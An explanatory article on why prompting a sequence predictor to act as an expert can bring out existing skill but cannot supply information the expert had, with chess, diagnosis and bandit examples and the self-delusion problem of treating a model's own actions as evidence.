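# Prompting Sequence Predictors to Act as More Capable or Better-Informed Agents

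## What does it mean to prompt a sequence predictor to act as an expert?

A sequence predictor is a model that gives the probability of the next item in a sequence (a word, a chess move, a reading from an instrument) given everything before it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as sequence predictors of text. People of very different ability wrote that text, so a good predictor has to continue a physicist's lecture differently from a schoolchild's homework. A user may therefore get better work from such a model simply by writing an opening that suggests an expert wrote it and letting the model continue. Many everyday prompts do this, and some proposals for obtaining superhuman research use the same idea.

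How well a sequence predictor can act as an expert depends on what the expert has that an ordinary writer lacks. A radiologist who reports on a patient has textbook knowledge, practice in reasoning from it, and the patient's scan. Naming a radiologist in the prompt may bring out the knowledge and some of the reasoning, but it does not supply the scan.

### From predicting moves to playing them

A predictor only outputs probabilities, so someone has to turn it into an agent. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use chess to explain this step in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model that can predict a grandmaster's moves can also generate moves, so it can play chess.

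Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built players of this sort, though from amateur games. Their ChessFormer models are small transformers, the neural-network design that language models use, trained to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. The models received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. To make a model play, a program fed it the text of the game so far and sampled a move from its prediction. Stockfish, a strong chess engine, replied. The program added the reply to the text and repeated the process until the game ended. If none of five sampled moves was legal, the model lost.

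The same loop works for any expert who alternates between acting and observing. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, write the actions as $a$ and the observations as $o$. After $t$ rounds, the program samples a further action from the model's prediction, given the whole history so far:

$$P(\text{next action} \mid a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$$

The resulting behaviour is that of a simulated agent. The formula treats the past actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ the same way whether a real expert chose them, as in the training data, or the model chose them, as in the loop. This can lead to self-delusion, the error of treating one's own actions as evidence about facts one never observed.

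### Two ways of asking for more

By default, the loop produces play typical of the training games. To get better play, a user has to change what the model conditions on. Conditioning on a fact means recomputing the probabilities using only the cases where that fact holds. A sequence predictor conditions on its context, which is the text it is continuing.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use a formula that makes the effect of a prompt easy to see. Suppose many people wrote the training data. Then the ideal prediction of a continuation $y$ after a context $x$ is a weighted average over them:

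$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i$ gives what person $i$ would write next, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that the context came from person $i$. Adding "White is a grandmaster" to the context moves the weights $g$ towards strong players but leaves the terms $f_i$ as they were after training. This is an idealisation, because a real network does not store a separate $f_i$ for each person but generalises across them, sometimes to people who never existed. It still captures the main effect of a prompt, which is to shift weight among continuations that training has already made available.

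A persona prompt shifts the weights by naming a strong actor. Chess models offer unusually clean examples because chess measures strength numerically, with the Elo rating. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on human games. Allie takes a code for each player's rating before the first move. The code blends a learned "weak" vector, standing for a rating of 500, with a learned "strong" vector, standing for 3000, so a rating of 2500 gives one fifth weak and four fifths strong. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) attach a text encoder to a fixed chess network so that a description of the player in ordinary English changes the moves.

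Sequence predictors also infer what kind of actor produced a sequence when the prompt doesn't say. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on game records without player ratings. A simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the same test on a network with random weights. Karvonen then extracted a "high skill" direction and added it to the activations, which is somewhat like giving the network a persona prompt. In ordinary games against Stockfish's weakest level, this raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. In games that began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like those of bad players, so the network predicts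 more bad moves. If that is right, naming an expert helps most when the context wrongly suggests a novice.

In outcome conditioning, the user specifies a result instead of an actor. Douglas and colleagues explain that the training sequences usually begin with a marker for success or failure, and the user sets the marker to success and samples the actions that follow. The model then samples from $P(a \mid s, R=1)$, where $a$ is the action, $s$ is the present state, and $R=1$ means that the agent got the reward. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that they use in their experiments, works this way with a desired total reward.

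Prompting for a strong player and prompting for a win can produce different moves. "Black is a grandmaster" conditions the predictor on the moves of strong players, including those from games they lost. If the prompt is "Black won" instead, the predictor is conditioned on moves that came before victories, many of which were made by weak players whose opponents blundered.

### Language models as simulators

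With language models, the idea grew into a general account of what these systems are. The essay *Simulators*, published under the pseudonym janus in September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, argued that a model such as GPT is closer to a set of rules that can generate many characters, whose goals are not the model's own. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the essay rejects the view that the model is an agent with a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published in February by researchers at Anthropic, extends this account to the assistants that people now use. A base model, which has had only pre-training, learns to simulate a large cast of characters as it learns to predict text. Post-training then adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which on this account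 mostly refines that one character. The paper claims no originality for the idea and leaves open how complete it is, in particular whether some of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from outside the character.

A persona prompt means something slightly different for a base model than for a post-trained assistant. A base model given the text "the following is by a world-class physicist" has to infer who is likely to be writing. An assistant given the prompt "You are a world-class physicist" already has a default character, which developers have trained to be accurate and helpful with or without that prompt. Results about one may therefore not apply to the other.

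The simulator view also implies a limit on what prompting can do. If a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues use this example to explain odd mistakes by assistants, and they conclude that a model's capabilities limit how well it can carry out a character's intentions. A prompt can correct mistakes that come from simulating a less knowledgeable character, but not mistakes that come from the model's own lack of knowledge.

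### What the expert has

Part of an expert's advantage is knowing facts that appear somewhere in the training text. A predictor may have an advantage over any single expert on these facts, because it has learned from all the experts. Abreu and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a network of invented facts. With 100 experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. This worked because the experts' errors were independent, so the right answer was usually the most common one. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

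Similarly, ChessFormer models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played chess at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an implicit majority vote that removes individual blunders. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain. The explanation depends on players making different mistakes, but writers often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a majority vote then favors them.

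When a model already has the relevant knowledge, the remaining problem is elicitation, or getting the model to use it. The best direct evidence comes from *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). They studied Maia-2, a network that predicts a human's move from the position and the players' ratings, and selected positions where raising the stated rating changes its prediction from a blunder to the best move. Simple classifiers recovered 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's activations with about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a given concept typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. The network represented the same information about the board at "novice" and "expert" settings but made less use of it at the novice setting. Jiao and colleagues confirmed this by retraining only the final layer, which turns activations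 into moves. This raised best-move accuracy for ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network could already solve these positions at its highest rating, so the experiment shows that a prompt can unlock or suppress existing ability, but gives no reason to think that a still higher rating would add any.

An expert is also skilled at working things out, and a prompt is a less reliable way to get this from a model. Chess is a useful test because both players see the whole board. Apart from preparation for a particular opponent, a grandmaster has no private facts about the position, so a shortfall in the model's play has to come from judgement or calculation. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie, a model trained on human games, performed at 2136 when it was given its opponent's rating and sampled its moves. Setting the rating to 2500 and always choosing the most probable move raised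 this to 2260, still well short of the stated rating. Zhang and colleagues then added a search, which explored about 50 continuations per move on average and more in positions where a human would stop to think, and Allie reached 2528. The search used Allie's own estimates of likely moves and likely winners, all learned from those games, so the gain came from extra computation and not from extra data.

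A mid-2026 preprint, *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), suggests the same. Carlson started from Maia-3, the move predictor in *Chessformer* (2026), and gave it an engine's evaluations of the 16 most likely moves. This improved the prediction of moves by 4.3% for players rated between 2800 and 2900, and by 21.9% for players above 3000. Carlson takes the larger improvement as a sign that calculation matters most at the top, where there is little data for the rating label. However, the highest group has only 105 players, and the study measured how well the system predicts human moves, not how well it plays.

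A network can still play chess well without searching. Google DeepMind's chess transformer reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 this way, a result that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes as grandmaster level. But it learned from evaluations that a chess engine had produced by searching, so its weights already captured the results of much calculation. When training hasn't supplied the skill a problem requires, the model has to work through the problem as it answers, and a persona prompt helps only to the extent that it gets the model to do that.

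### Information about the particular case

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader with a private data feed, who buys when the price is about to rise, sells when it is about to fall, and always profits. A model learns from the trader's record, which leaves out the feed. In that record, every day starts the same way, the trader buys or sells, and a profit follows. If rises and falls are equally common, the best possible prediction is "buy" with probability one half, and an agent that acts on it loses money half the time. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the record does not contain the information that decided each trade.

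Asking a model to act more capable is different from asking it to act better informed, even though one prompt often does both. A model can meet the first request using only its weights, if it learned enough in training, but to meet a request for information about a particular case, it has to be given that information.

Facts like the trader's feed are hidden information, meaning that the expert used them when acting but they are neither in the predictor's context nor recoverable from its training. What counts as hidden depends on the predictor. A scan attached to the prompt is no longer hidden from a model that can read it, and Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to identify the situation. A more capable model can also infer more from the same context, so the boundary between hidden information and skill shifts a little as models improve. In the trader's case,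 even a more capable model could not infer what the feed showed, because the mornings look identical.

Hidden information does further damage when it acts as a confounder, an unseen variable that influences both an action and its result. The coming price movement leads the trader to buy, and it also makes the purchase profitable. Anyone who watches the trader buy can conclude that the price will rise:

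$$P(\text{rise} \mid \text{buy}) = 1$$

That inference holds because the trader would not have bought otherwise. When the model picks the action itself, its chance of buying is one half whichever way the price is heading, and the purchase carries no news. Causal theory calls an action set in this way an intervention and writes it $do(a)$:

$$P(\text{rise} \mid do(\text{buy})) = P(\text{rise}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

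The probability of a profit likewise falls from 1 to 1/2. But the word "buy" looks the same whoever chose it, so a predictor that has learned only from the trader's record will forecast a profit in both cases.

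## Why does naming an expert not supply what the expert knew?

The trader's feed is an extreme case, because without it every morning looks the same. Usually the context holds some evidence about the hidden fact, such as a patient's age and symptoms. Even then, the way any model produces its action limits how well it can do.

Let $c$ be the context, including any persona prompt, and let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, for example what is wrong with the patient. To produce an action $A$, the program computes the model's probabilities from $c$ and uses a random number to pick one of the options. Training fixed the model's weights before this patient arrived, and the random number has nothing to do with the patient. Two patients with identical contexts therefore face the same distribution of answers, even if they have different diseases:

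$$P(A = a \mid \theta, c) = P(A = a \mid c)$$

Given the context, the action and the hidden fact share no information, or $I(A; \theta \mid c) = 0$ in the notation of information theory.

That limits what the model can earn. Write $U(a, \theta)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the hidden fact is $\theta$, and $P(\theta \mid c)$ for how often each $\theta$ really occurs among cases with this context. The model's average payoff then satisfies

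$$\sum_a P(a \mid c) \Big[ \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid c)\, U(a, \theta) \Big] \;\le\; \max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid c)\, U(a, \theta)$$

The bracket is the average reward from always taking action $a$ in this context. The left-hand side is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The model therefore does at most as well as the best action it could choose without the expert's knowledge.

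An expert who sees $\theta$ can pick the best action for each value of $\theta$, which gives an expected payoff of $\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid c) \max_a U(a, \theta)$. Decision theorists call the difference between this and the best uninformed payoff the value of perfect information, because it is the most that anyone should pay to learn $\theta$ before acting. A stronger model or a cleverer prompt can raise the payoff only as far as the best uninformed payoff. To raise that limit, the context must include new information about $\theta$, such as a measurement or the answer to a question.

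### A guess that reads like an observation

The same ceiling applies to a human cardiologist who receives that one page and nothing else. But the cardiologist would notice that the scan was missing and ask for it. A simulated cardiologist continues the kind of record that real ones wrote after they had looked at the scan. If the training records leave the scan out, the ideal prediction of what comes next is

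$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_\theta P(a \mid \theta, c)\, P(\theta \mid c)$$

The first factor describes what the expert does on seeing $\theta$, and the second is the probability of $\theta$ given the context. Ortega and colleagues point out that sampling from this sum is equivalent to drawing a value of $\theta$ according to its probability, then acting as an expert who had seen that value. The network's answers have the same distribution as if it followed these steps, but it doesn't have to carry them out internally.

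Ortega and colleagues identify the procedure as Thompson sampling, an established trial-and-error method in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random, acts on it, and learns from the result. Under broad conditions, an agent that gets many tries and learns correctly from them converges on the expert's behaviour, but a single diagnosis allows only one try.

Leo Gao made the corresponding argument about language models in 2021, when he discussed behaviour cloning, which means training a model to give high probability to what human experts did in recorded demonstrations. Gao counts prompting GPT-3 to act like an agent as a case of this, since the model learned from whatever demonstrations its training text contained. When the expert had information the model lacks, the model in effect guesses the missing facts and acts as confidently as if it had observed them. A simulated radiologist might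 give the size of a lesion in millimetres without having received a scan, because real radiology reports give sizes.

Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017) had already proved something close to this in robotics. In *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, they trained robots to explore unknown spaces by imitating a "clairvoyant oracle", a planner that could see the whole map. They showed that the trained robot in effect imitates a "hallucinating oracle", which works out which maps are still possible given the measurements so far and acts on those. The robot copied the oracle's estimates of each action's value rather than how often the oracle took it, so it could choose the action with the best average value.

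This worked well. Choudhury and colleagues guarantee near-optimal performance for the version of the problem without travel costs. Later that year, *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) reported that a policy trained on simulated offices explored data from a real office desk better than all the hand-designed rules it was compared with. But exploration is a relatively easy task for an imitator that lacks information, because the robot gets new measurements with every move without having to choose to gather them, whereas a doctor has to decide to order a test.

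### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a patient reports chest pain, and 30% of patients with the same description have heart disease. A correct diagnosis scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. The experts in the training records had all seen a scan that shows whether the patient has heart disease, but the records don't mention the scan. Anyone who hasn't seen it can order a decisive test, which deducts 0.1 points from their score.

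| Strategy | Calculation | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert who has seen the scan | always right | 1 |
| Order the test, then diagnose | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always answer "something else" | right in 70% of cases | 0.7 |
| Sample from the simulated expert | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.58 |

The value of perfect information is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the test is well worth its price. The simulated expert does worse than someone who gives every patient the same answer. It diagnoses heart disease in 30% of patients because real experts did, but most of the patients it diagnoses don't have the disease.

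A user can avoid this particular loss by having the model always take the most probable action, which restores the payoff to 0.7. The payoff doesn't reach 0.9 because the model still never orders the test. The experts in the records already knew what was wrong and never ordered it, so the model gives it a probability of zero and won't select it by sampling either.

Real records would be more mixed. Suppose that in 40% of them the doctor had not seen the scan and ordered the test, and that nothing earlier in the record shows which doctors these were. The simulation then orders the test for 40% of patients and guesses for the rest, so it scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.71. This illustrates Gao's point that an imitator asks questions as often as the person it copies, although it has less information and should ask more. Here it should order the test every time.

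Copying an oracle's value estimates, as Choudhury and colleagues did, has a related weakness, because those estimates assume that whoever acts next will know everything. Suppose the doctor could also wait a day without penalty. An all-knowing doctor would get the diagnosis right tomorrow with or without the test, so waiting has an estimated value of 1 and the test only 0.9. The learner would therefore wait, even though it would know no more tomorrow.

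Self-delusion can add to the damage if the model goes on writing after the diagnosis and treats its own answer as evidence.

### Silent failure, and gaps in skill

In principle, a user could prevent this by putting every fact the expert had into the prompt, but Gao thinks that is impractical because people rely on so much that they never state. If the user forgets a fact, the model generates an answer rather than a question about what's missing, and the answer reads just as it would have with the fact included.

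Tests of predictive accuracy won't reveal the problem either, because the model's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 in the example are exactly right as predictions of what the expert would say. A patient who reads only one answer can't see the uncertainty in those probabilities, though someone who ran the prompt twenty times would see the answers disagree.

Gao also considers the reverse case, where the model has more knowledge than the person it imitates. It then produces the questions that person would ask, fails to use what it could have worked out without them, and reaches the decision that person would have made. Similarly, the chess network blundered at novice ratings in positions it could solve. Gao considers this the less dangerous of the two errors, though it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate a model. A single model can make both errors if the person knew more than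 the model does about one subject and less about another.

The argument applies to skill as well as facts. Gao imagines a person and a model doing the same sum, each able to use a calculator for a small penalty. A person who is quick at mental arithmetic rarely uses it. A model that copies this person also rarely uses it, even if its own arithmetic is poor, so it writes down a wrong number as confidently as the person would write the right one. If the model is better at arithmetic than the person it copies, it uses the calculator too often.

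As in chess, no fact is hidden in this case, so the information bound would allow a perfect score. But users can't tell from a confident wrong answer whether the model lacked information or skill, so they don't know whether it needed another fact or more time to work.

Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. Christiano expects no serious trouble when the user has information the AI lacks, since the AI can predict from the inputs it has. He is right about prediction, but the diagnosis example suggests that he underestimates the trouble that can arise when someone acts on the prediction.

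His main worry is a gap in ability between the imitator and the person it imitates. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, with the pile collapsing otherwise. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the person never demonstrates that. Similarly, the medical test is missing from the experts' records because they had no use for it.

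Gao saw the made-up facts in GPT-2's and GPT-3's output as examples of this problem. He expected it to persist even in superhuman imitators, because nothing in the training objective rewards a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge. He adds that training with rewards can encourage this match, since overconfidence then lowers the reward. The argument therefore applies more directly to base models than to assistants later trained with rewards.

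### The poisoned doors

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) designed a small game in which imitating a better-informed expert goes much worse than in the diagnosis example. The player faces $N$ doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code, which the player must find by trial and error. Opening it gives a reward of 1, and a wrong code gives 0. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each round, gives a reward of 2, and the other unlocked doors give −2.

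The expert knows where the good door is and opens it at once, for a payoff of 2. A player without that knowledge should learn the code and collect 1 every round. But an imitator finds that the expert opens each of the unlocked doors equally often, and does the same, so its average payoff is

$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

With four doors this comes to −0.67, and with many doors it approaches −2. Taking the most likely action doesn't help here, although it did with the diagnosis, because the unlocked doors are tied for most likely and the locked door, the only safe choice, has probability zero.

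Weihs and colleagues ran the game with four doors and a code of ten digits, each with three possible values. They compared 15 training methods, with about 300,000 training steps for each model:

- The methods that only imitated scored between −0.59 and −0.62, close to the predicted −0.67.
- Pure reinforcement learning, which learns from the payoffs by trial and error, scored 0. There are 59,049 possible codes, so it probably never found the right one.
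- Imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored −0.17 at best. The player first had to unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors.
- The team's own method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the most that an uninformed player can reliably get. It imitates the expert only in situations where the student could reproduce the expert's choice from what it sees, and learns from payoffs everywhere else.

ADVISOR could consult an expert in any situation, including ones the expert would never have got into. None of the four methods that learned from recorded demonstrations, including a variant of ADVISOR, scored above 0. In the recordings, nobody ever goes near the locked door. The results from recordings may be more relevant to language models, because their pre-training text is also a fixed set of recordings.

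The doors illustrate a general theorem in the same paper. Let $S$ be the full situation and $o = f(S)$ the part of it that the student can see. If the student is flexible enough to learn any rule based on $o$, then perfect imitation produces

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = E\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

where $\pi$ stands for the probabilities of the actions. The student plays the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the student. This is the earlier sum over $\theta$ in different notation.

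Imitation training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to what the teacher did. The student has to use the same probabilities in all situations that look identical to it. By Gibbs' inequality, the penalty is smallest when these probabilities equal the teacher's average over those situations. This calculation doesn't involve payoffs, so the average can be a terrible way to act.

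Weihs and colleagues call the mismatch between teacher and student the imitation gap, and it also matters when developers deliberately train a model on a better-informed teacher. In another experiment, they varied how far the teacher and the student could see while searching a grid for a goal. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther, although the widest gaps weren't always the most harmful. This suggests that a less informed expert can be better to simulate. In the diagnosis example, prompting the model to simulate a doctor who had not yet seen any results would lead it to order the test and earn 0.9, provided the training records contained such doctors and the prompt picked them out.

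In another test, a player has to cross a dark grid blocked by walls or lava, and can turn on the lights with a switch. The expert plans its route from a complete map, so it never touches the switch, and the student sees perfect steps paired with a black screen. In the version where the lights stay on after one flip, the best pure imitator earned 0 on the lava grid and 0.11 on the walled grid, out of a maximum of 1. ADVISOR earned 0.8 and 0.45. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0 and 0.05, so the switch was also hard to discover by trial and error, and copying an expert that never uses it doesn't fully explain the imitators' low scores.

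### When the persona misleads

Up to this point, the persona has left the model's estimate of $\theta$ alone. In real text, who is writing says something about what they are writing about. Cardiologists write mostly about people with heart trouble, so a good predictor that reads "by a cardiologist" should expect heart disease more than it did before. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta \mid \text{persona}, c) \propto P(\text{persona} \mid \theta, c)\, P(\theta \mid c)$$

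with $c$ now standing for the rest of the context. Return to the patient with chest pain, and suppose that in the training records people with heart disease were a little over nine times as likely as the others to have a cardiologist write about them. Then the word "cardiologist" raises the model's probability of heart disease from 0.3 to 0.8.

If the user added the word only to get a writer who reasons better from the facts, the patient's real chance of heart disease is still 0.3, but the model now imitates a writer who also expects different facts. The sampled diagnosis is right with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, down from 0.58. Taking the most likely answer is even less accurate, because the model then diagnoses every patient with heart disease and is right 30% of the time.

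Something like this seems to happen in medical language models. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five models patient descriptions and asked whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The descriptions covered 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) and 201 routine cases. The prompts differed only in the sentence that told the model it was, for example, an emergency physician or an emergency nurse.

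These two personas raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones. Medical personas also raised the share of cases the models called urgent, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. The models ran at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

The pattern would fit a persona that led the models to assume emergencies were common, which helps with patients who may have had a stroke and hurts with people who have minor complaints. Alternatively, emergency physicians may prefer a false alarm to a missed stroke, and the models may have copied this preference without rating an emergency as more likely. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Abdullahi and colleagues also didn't try a primary-care physician persona, which would have been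 a useful check because it should do better on the routine cases under either explanation.

Specifying a temperament had even less predictable effects. When Abdullahi and colleagues described the emergency physician in the prompt as "bold" or "cautious", two of the models classified more cases as urgent with the cautious version, and two others did so with the bold version.

A persona carries information when the person who chose it knew something about $\theta$. Suppose a nurse looks at each patient's heart trace and writes "cardiologist" in the prompt when the trace looks wrong. If the nurse's referrals are as accurate as those in the training records, 80% of the patients with that prompt have heart disease. The model's 80% estimate is then correct, and its diagnosis is right 68% of the time if it samples and 80% if it picks the most likely answer. The bound still holds because the prompt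 is part of the context, and the nurse has added information about the hidden fact to it.

So the same word in front of the same description can give an accuracy of 38% or 68%, depending on why someone wrote the word, and the model has no access to that reason. A fixed template that opens every patient's case with "You are a world-class cardiologist" gives the model no information about any particular patient.

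## What goes wrong when the simulated expert treats its own actions as evidence?

A simulated expert that has to guess a hidden fact may guess wrong. If the model keeps going, that mistake may lead to more, because the guess is now part of its context and looks exactly like a choice by someone who knew the fact. Ortega and colleagues show how this happens in a very small problem they call prize-or-frog.

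One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize. An expert learns $\theta$ and opens that box. A model then trains on many records of the expert's behavior that omit $\theta$. Each record contains only the action $a$ (box 1 or box 2) and the observation $o$ (+1 for a prize, −1 for a frog). Since the expert always opens the box with the prize, $o$ is +1 in every record.

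Suppose the model watches the expert open box 1. Only one arrangement of the boxes fits that choice, so the model can correctly predict a prize:

$$P(o{=}{+}1 \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o{=}{+}1 \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It gives each box a probability of one half and samples one. If it repeats the same calculation, it will predict a prize with certainty whichever box it happened to pick. But a random number made this choice, so the probabilities for $\theta$ should stay where they were:

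$$P(o{=}{+}1 \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o{=}{+}1 \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The stock trader's purchases led to the same two numbers. Prize-or-frog also makes it easy to see what happens after the box is open, when the model has to combine its action with what it saw. Ortega and colleagues compare the two ways of doing this. Apart from the scaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1, they are:

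$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta)$$

The only difference is the term $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ when the hidden fact is $\theta$. The term belongs in the formula if the expert acted, because the expert's choice carried information about $\theta$. If the model acted, its chance of choosing $a$ was the same for every $\theta$, so the term would be a constant and cancel out. A model that keeps the expert's version of the term wrongly treats its own action as evidence about $\theta$.

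Say the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. The prize is then certainly in box 2 according to the second formula. The first formula gives zero for both boxes, because no expert ever opened a box with a frog in it. A real network would still output something, but its training did not determine what.

More records wouldn't fix this. The records would look the same if both boxes always contained prizes and the expert opened one at random: half would show box 1 and a prize, and half would show box 2 and a prize. But in that case the model would be right to expect a prize from whichever box it opened. Records that leave out $\theta$ therefore don't determine $P(o \mid do(a))$. Calculating it also requires knowing or assuming what the expert's choice depended on.

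It also matters whether the hidden fact came before the action. If the player picked a box and a stagehand then put the prize in it, the pick would determine where the prize was, and conditioning on the pick would be correct.

Ortega and colleagues point out that conventional control and reinforcement learning avoid the error automatically. There, the agent's choice only selects which distribution of outcomes applies and isn't itself part of the probability model, which gives the second formula. The error appears when a single model predicts both the actions and their results, as a sequence predictor does.

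### Twenty pulls at a slot machine

The prize-or-frog game ends after one move. To test whether a model can recover from a bad guess, Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms can pay out at different rates. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given all of these probabilities but not which arm is best, and it imitates the expert for twenty rounds.

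After each pull, the model updates the odds that the pulled arm is the best one rather than some particular other arm. The table shows the factor it multiplies those odds by.

| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arm pays | (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 18 | 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 |
| The arm pays nothing | (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 |

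When the model conditions on its own actions, even a pull that yields no reward doubles the odds in favour of the arm. The failure alone would cut the odds to a third, but the model also treats the pull as an expert's choice, which multiplies them by six.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each kind, with the best arm labelled 1. In one of the conditioning runs, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won in only five of the 20. Another run found the best arm early and stayed with it. The third shows the error most clearly. In the first ten rounds, the model won on two of its five pulls of arm 2, then tried arm 1 for the first time in the tenth round and won. It then pulled arm 2 nine times in a row. By the factors in the table, the odds after those ten rounds were 144 to 1 in favour of arm 2 over arm 1. Intervening would have given odds of 9 to 1 in favour of arm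 1.

The three intervening runs tried more arms at the start, and all ended on the best one. In their last five rounds, 14 of the 15 pulls were of arm 1.

Six runs are weak evidence, but a calculation from the same probabilities supports the same conclusion. A model that has become almost certain that a wrong arm is best will, like the expert, pull that arm in 60% of rounds and the truly best arm in 10%. With conditioning, the odds of the wrong arm over the best one grow by a factor of about 1.7 in a typical round, so the model becomes more certain of its mistake as the results come in. With intervening, the odds shrink by about a third per round.

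The intervening model does Thompson sampling. In each round it draws a value of $\theta$ at random, acts on it, and learns only from the result. (Standard Thompson sampling pulls the best arm for the drawn value, whereas this model also copies the expert's occasional lapses.) While the model is uncertain, its draws vary, so it tries many arms. When it draws a wrong value it tends to lose, which makes it less likely to draw that value again. The conditioning model draws values in the same way, but it also raises a value's probability each time it acts on it, and this can outweigh the effect of the losses.

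A better expert makes the problem worse. If the expert pulls the best arm with probability $p$ and divides the rest equally among the other four, a model that conditions on its own pull multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/4} = \frac{4p}{1-p}$$

before it looks at the result. For someone who pulls at random, $p$ is 0.2 and the factor is 1, so there is no self-delusion. Once $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, a losing pull counts in the arm's favour. At $p = 0.9$ the factor is 36. So a prompt that names a more reliable expert gives the model no information about the arms, but makes it put more weight on its own guesses.

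### When the actions are words

For a language model, writing a word is an action and reading the user's words is an observation. Ortega and colleagues work through a conversation of four words. The user writes $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$, the user writes $x_3$, and the model has to predict $x_4$. Again $\theta$ stands for whatever the human writers of the training text knew and the model doesn't. A model that treats all three words alike arrives at

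$$P(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x_1 \mid \theta)\, P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)\, P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

whereas the correct calculation leaves out the factor for the model's own word, $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$:

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x_1 \mid \theta)\, P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

The model's word $x_2$ still belongs in the last factor. If the user replies "no, that's wrong", the model needs $x_2$ to interpret the reply, even though it shouldn't treat $x_2$ itself as evidence.

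The chest pain example shows how large this error can be. As before, 30% of such patients have heart disease, and the doctors in the training records had seen a scan. Suppose those doctors named the right condition 95% of the time. The simulated doctor has no scan, but the model happens to sample the words "heart disease". If it treats these as the words of a doctor who had seen one, it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the probability of heart disease rises from 30% to 89%. When a blood test that is right 90% of the time then comes back negative, the model's probability falls to about 48%, although the correct figure is below 5%.

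Asking the simulated doctor how sure it is may not help. If the model is still continuing the same kind of record, it predicts what a doctor who had seen the scan would reply.

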